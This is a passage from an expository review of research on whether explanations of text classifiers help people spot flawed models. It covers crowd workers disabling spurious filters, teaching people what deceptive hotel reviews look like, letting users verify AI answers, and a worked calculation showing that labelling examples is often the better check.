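Two further tests concerned poor generalisation. One used the newsgroup messages about religion, this time without headers and footers, and the other used reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

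| | Newsgroup messages | Clothing reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Filters disabled, out of 30 | 14.33 | 6 |
| Macro-F1 on the same source | 0.853 before, 0.828 after | 0.862 before, 0.856 after |
| Macro-F1 on a new source | 0.731 before, 0.799 after (web pages) | 0.695 before, 0.701 after (music reviews) |

The newsgroup networks had learned the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Gregg, which are useless on other websites. The clothing networks had a subtler fault, a filter that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old" because parents often write that their child loves a product. Workers rejected this filter, but the networks already relied mostly on sensible patterns, so there was less to gain.

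The number of rejected filters might help people judge a single model. Workers rejected almost half of the newsgroup filters but only a fifth of the clothing filters, and the newsgroup networks had the more serious fault. However, two tasks are too few to set a threshold. In another experiment, workers rejected more than a third of the filters in networks with a macro-F1 of 0.950, though those networks had a gender bias.

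#### Faults that workers left in

Those networks classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured bias by how far the error rates for texts about men and for texts about women differed from the overall rate. Disabling the rejected filters reduced this difference from 0.338 to 0.149 for nurses mistaken for surgeons, and from 0.250 to 0.163 for surgeons mistaken for nurses.

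With a classifier of abusive messages, the same procedure widened one of the gaps, in harmless messages wrongly called abusive, from 0.232 to 0.303. Workers had kept filters that responded to fragments such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. A relevant word in a word cloud can therefore hide an irrelevant one. When a single annotator followed a stricter rule and disabled every filter involving gender, the gap fell to 0.205, but macro-F1 fell by four points.

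The method is also hard to apply to other networks. With an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, the workers' ratings no longer predicted which parts mattered. BERT has 768 features at the corresponding point, so asking ten workers about each would take 7,680 answers instead of 300.

### Teaching people what to look for

Some evidence looks unreasonable only because people don't know the pattern behind it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, returned to the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Their classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of an invented review, which seems arbitrary unless you know that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

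Three experiments each had 480 crowd workers. In the first, most workers took a short tutorial before judging 20 reviews without help. The tutorial gave them written guidelines, ten examples with highlighted words, or both. Workers who took a tutorial were about 60% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the classifier. Every tutorial led to higher accuracy than no training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples.

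Choosing examples carefully made no clear difference, although it had helped people choose between the newsgroup classifiers. This may be because the tasks differ. A word like "Posting" looks wrong as soon as people see it, but a learner has to remember what "Chicago" indicates and apply it to a new review. In a separate study with 16 graduate students, all 12 who saw examples were confused about why the words were highlighted.

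The second experiment added help during the task itself. After a tutorial, workers who saw highlights in two colours, one for each class, were correct about 70% of the time. Single-colour highlights, which showed importance but not direction, didn't significantly improve accuracy over no help. Adding the predicted class to the two-colour highlights made no significant difference.

The colours also show counter-evidence, which might have helped the participants who compared the two review classifiers in 2019. But this is a guess, since Lai and colleagues measured how well people judged reviews and did not ask them to judge a model.

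Their third experiment suggests that how easily people learn from a model is a poor guide to its quality. BERT's accuracy was 90.9%, higher than the simple classifier's, but people did worse with BERT's explanations. A user who preferred the model with the clearer highlights might therefore choose the weaker one.

A tutorial would also have to be based on a good model. A tutorial based on an underfitting classifier would teach the obvious words the classifier had learned and leave out the phrases it had missed, so users would come to see those gaps as normal.

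### Putting the pattern into words

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, tried to explain such words instead of only highlighting them. They trained simple classifiers on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels and found 30 words that were consistently useful. They then used language models to suggest writing habits that might explain these words. The suggested explanation for "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium" was that invented reviews often use general terms and prominent place or brand names.

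A language model can make up a convincing reason for almost anything, so the researchers tested the descriptions. Four language models classified the reviews with and without the descriptions, and were two to five percentage points more accurate with them. The descriptions therefore contain some real information, though the gain is modest.

A test on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles shows more clearly why a description can be better than a word. The classifier that used only words had an F1 of 0.88 on Chicago hotels, but 0.70 on the other cities. Its accuracy on those cities rose from 74.0% to 77.9% when the researchers added scores for how well each review fitted the described patterns. With the descriptions alone, accuracy was 71.7%, lower than with words alone.

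A reader who calls "Chicago" a bad reason is thus wrong about the original data but right to worry about other cities. A description that makes the word seem sensible may end that worry, even though the classifier still relies on the word and not on the habit behind it. Someone could also invent a defence of "Posting", such as that atheists post more often. A useful description would have to include where the pattern is likely to hold as well as why it exists.

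Some evidence suggests that descriptions of patterns help people. Qu and colleagues report an earlier study with 220 crowd workers, in which those who read descriptions of the patterns were significantly better at spotting invented reviews on their own than those who saw only highlighted words. They also interviewed eight people who used both kinds of explanation. The highlighted words alone confused all eight, who tried to work out their own reasons for the highlights. With descriptions, seven accepted some patterns and rejected others.

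The researchers acknowledge that a description may not be faithful to the classifier, and they did not ask anyone to judge a weak classifier. The results support describing patterns as a way to make evidence easier to understand, but it is unknown whether this helps people reject a bad model.

### Giving people something to check

Another approach is to let people check an answer themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to support this with 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To check them, participants had the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model.

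| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't significant, but they conceal a large difference in how many wrong answers people caught. This share can be estimated from the table. Let d be the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Correct judgements consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while accepted answers consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves

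correct judgements − answers accepted = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d)

This means people spotted about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the three paragraphs and only 41% with the written explanation. Irons and colleagues confirm that people with written explanations were significantly worse at this. They did so well overall because they accepted nearly all of the right answers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to written explanations. The researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although some of its explanations disputed the answer anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would judge whether the answer was correct, so people may have trusted the explanations as an independent check. Explanations that gave both sides might have misled them less.

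In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do when they have both an explanation and the source material. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false, and asked them to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two documents on which the system had based its verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

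People relied heavily on the documents. About 64% opened both of them for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% followed links to outside sources. This may be mainly because having the documents on the same screen was convenient. Participants said they used them in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. But those who had a written explanation were less likely to open everything (55% or 57%, compared with 83% of those without one).

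Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. The study is also a chapter in Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis doesn't provide independent support.

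The AI system in this study was right about only four of the eight claims, no better than chance. People noticed many of its errors, but nobody asked them whether the system was worth using. They would have needed to keep count of the errors to judge that.

It is also unclear what a user of a review classifier could check. The evidence that a review is positive is its text, which is already on the screen. A person who reads it and decides whether the classifier was right has in effect labelled an example.

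### Labelling examples instead

Labelling is the obvious alternative to all of these methods, and it is possible to work out how many labels a user would need. Treat the macro-F1 scores of the two review classifiers, 0.90 and 0.81, as accuracies. Suppose the user tests each classifier on a separate random sample and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of reviews per model is

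n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.19) / (0.90 − 0.81)²

= 7.84 × 0.2439 / 0.0081 ≈ 236

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results vary from review to review, and the last is the square of the difference in accuracy. At 15 seconds per review, one person would label 236 reviews in about an hour.

Testing both models on the same reviews usually requires fewer reviews. The middle term then becomes D − 0.09², where D is the share of reviews on which the models disagree. If the models make their mistakes independently, D is 25.2% and the number of reviews needed stays at 236. That number falls if they tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely for two networks of the same design.

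Most of these reviews don't even need a label, because a review on which the classifiers agree can't show which is better. The user can run both on unlabelled reviews and label only those on which they disagree:

| Share of reviews on which the models disagree | Reviews to run | Reviews to label |
|---|---|---|
| 25.2% (independent mistakes) | 236 | about 60 |
| 18% (many shared mistakes) | 166 | about 30 |
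| 9% (all possible mistakes shared) | 79 | about 7 |

The middle row is an invented example, and the formula is only approximate for a number as small as seven. But a lay user can manage even 60 labels, so the disagreements that the 2019 experiment left out are the best place to look for the better model.

For underfitting, labelling is clearly a better method than explanations. At the best rate in the review experiment, a person would need explanations for about 145 reviews to choose the better model 80% of the time. With labels, about 21 reviews are enough, even if the models' mistakes are independent. The first factor in the formula shrinks to 0.84² here because the goal, as with explanations, is only to choose correctly 80% of the time, without a test for statistical significance.

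A user with only one model has to compare it with a target. To find out that a classifier with 81% accuracy falls short of a 90% target, they would need about 104 labelled reviews for the same 80% chance and 5% risk. That is far more than the 15 tweets that participants labelled in the study of offensive-language classifiers, but at 15 seconds per review it would take less than half an hour.

#### When labels fail

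These numbers assume that the labels are right. If a user mislabels 5% of the reviews at random, the measured gap between the two classifiers shrinks from 9 points to 8.1, and the number of reviews needed per model rises from 236 to about 350. On some tasks, people can't provide useful labels. Crowd workers without help did barely better than guessing when they tried to spot invented hotel reviews, so their labels would be of little use for telling a good classifier from a bad one. For this task, the labels would have to come from records of who stayed at the hotel.

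Labels also mislead users when they come from the same flawed source as the training data, and collecting more of them makes this worse. By the same formula, about 423 labelled newsgroup messages per model would usually be enough to show a significant advantage for the classifier that relied on headers. With the new web pages, about 263 per model would usually be enough to show a significant advantage for the cleaned classifier. Similarly, in *FIND*, disabling bad filters lowered the score on the original source, so a user who checked only that score might undo a useful repair.

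Rare faults are hard to detect even with labels from the right source. In the film-review example, a random sample of 236 reviews would include at most about eight with the misleading word. The model would get roughly half of those right, leaving about four extra mistakes, which are easy to overlook.

Explanations have their clearest advantage over labels when the labels mislead, as in the newsgroup study. A user who notices "Posting" in an explanation learns to collect labels for texts without message headers. The explanation would only have to raise a suspicion, and the user could then use the new labels to check whether the fault matters. This would work for any fault that shows up as an odd word in the explanation, as long as the user can find texts from outside the original source.
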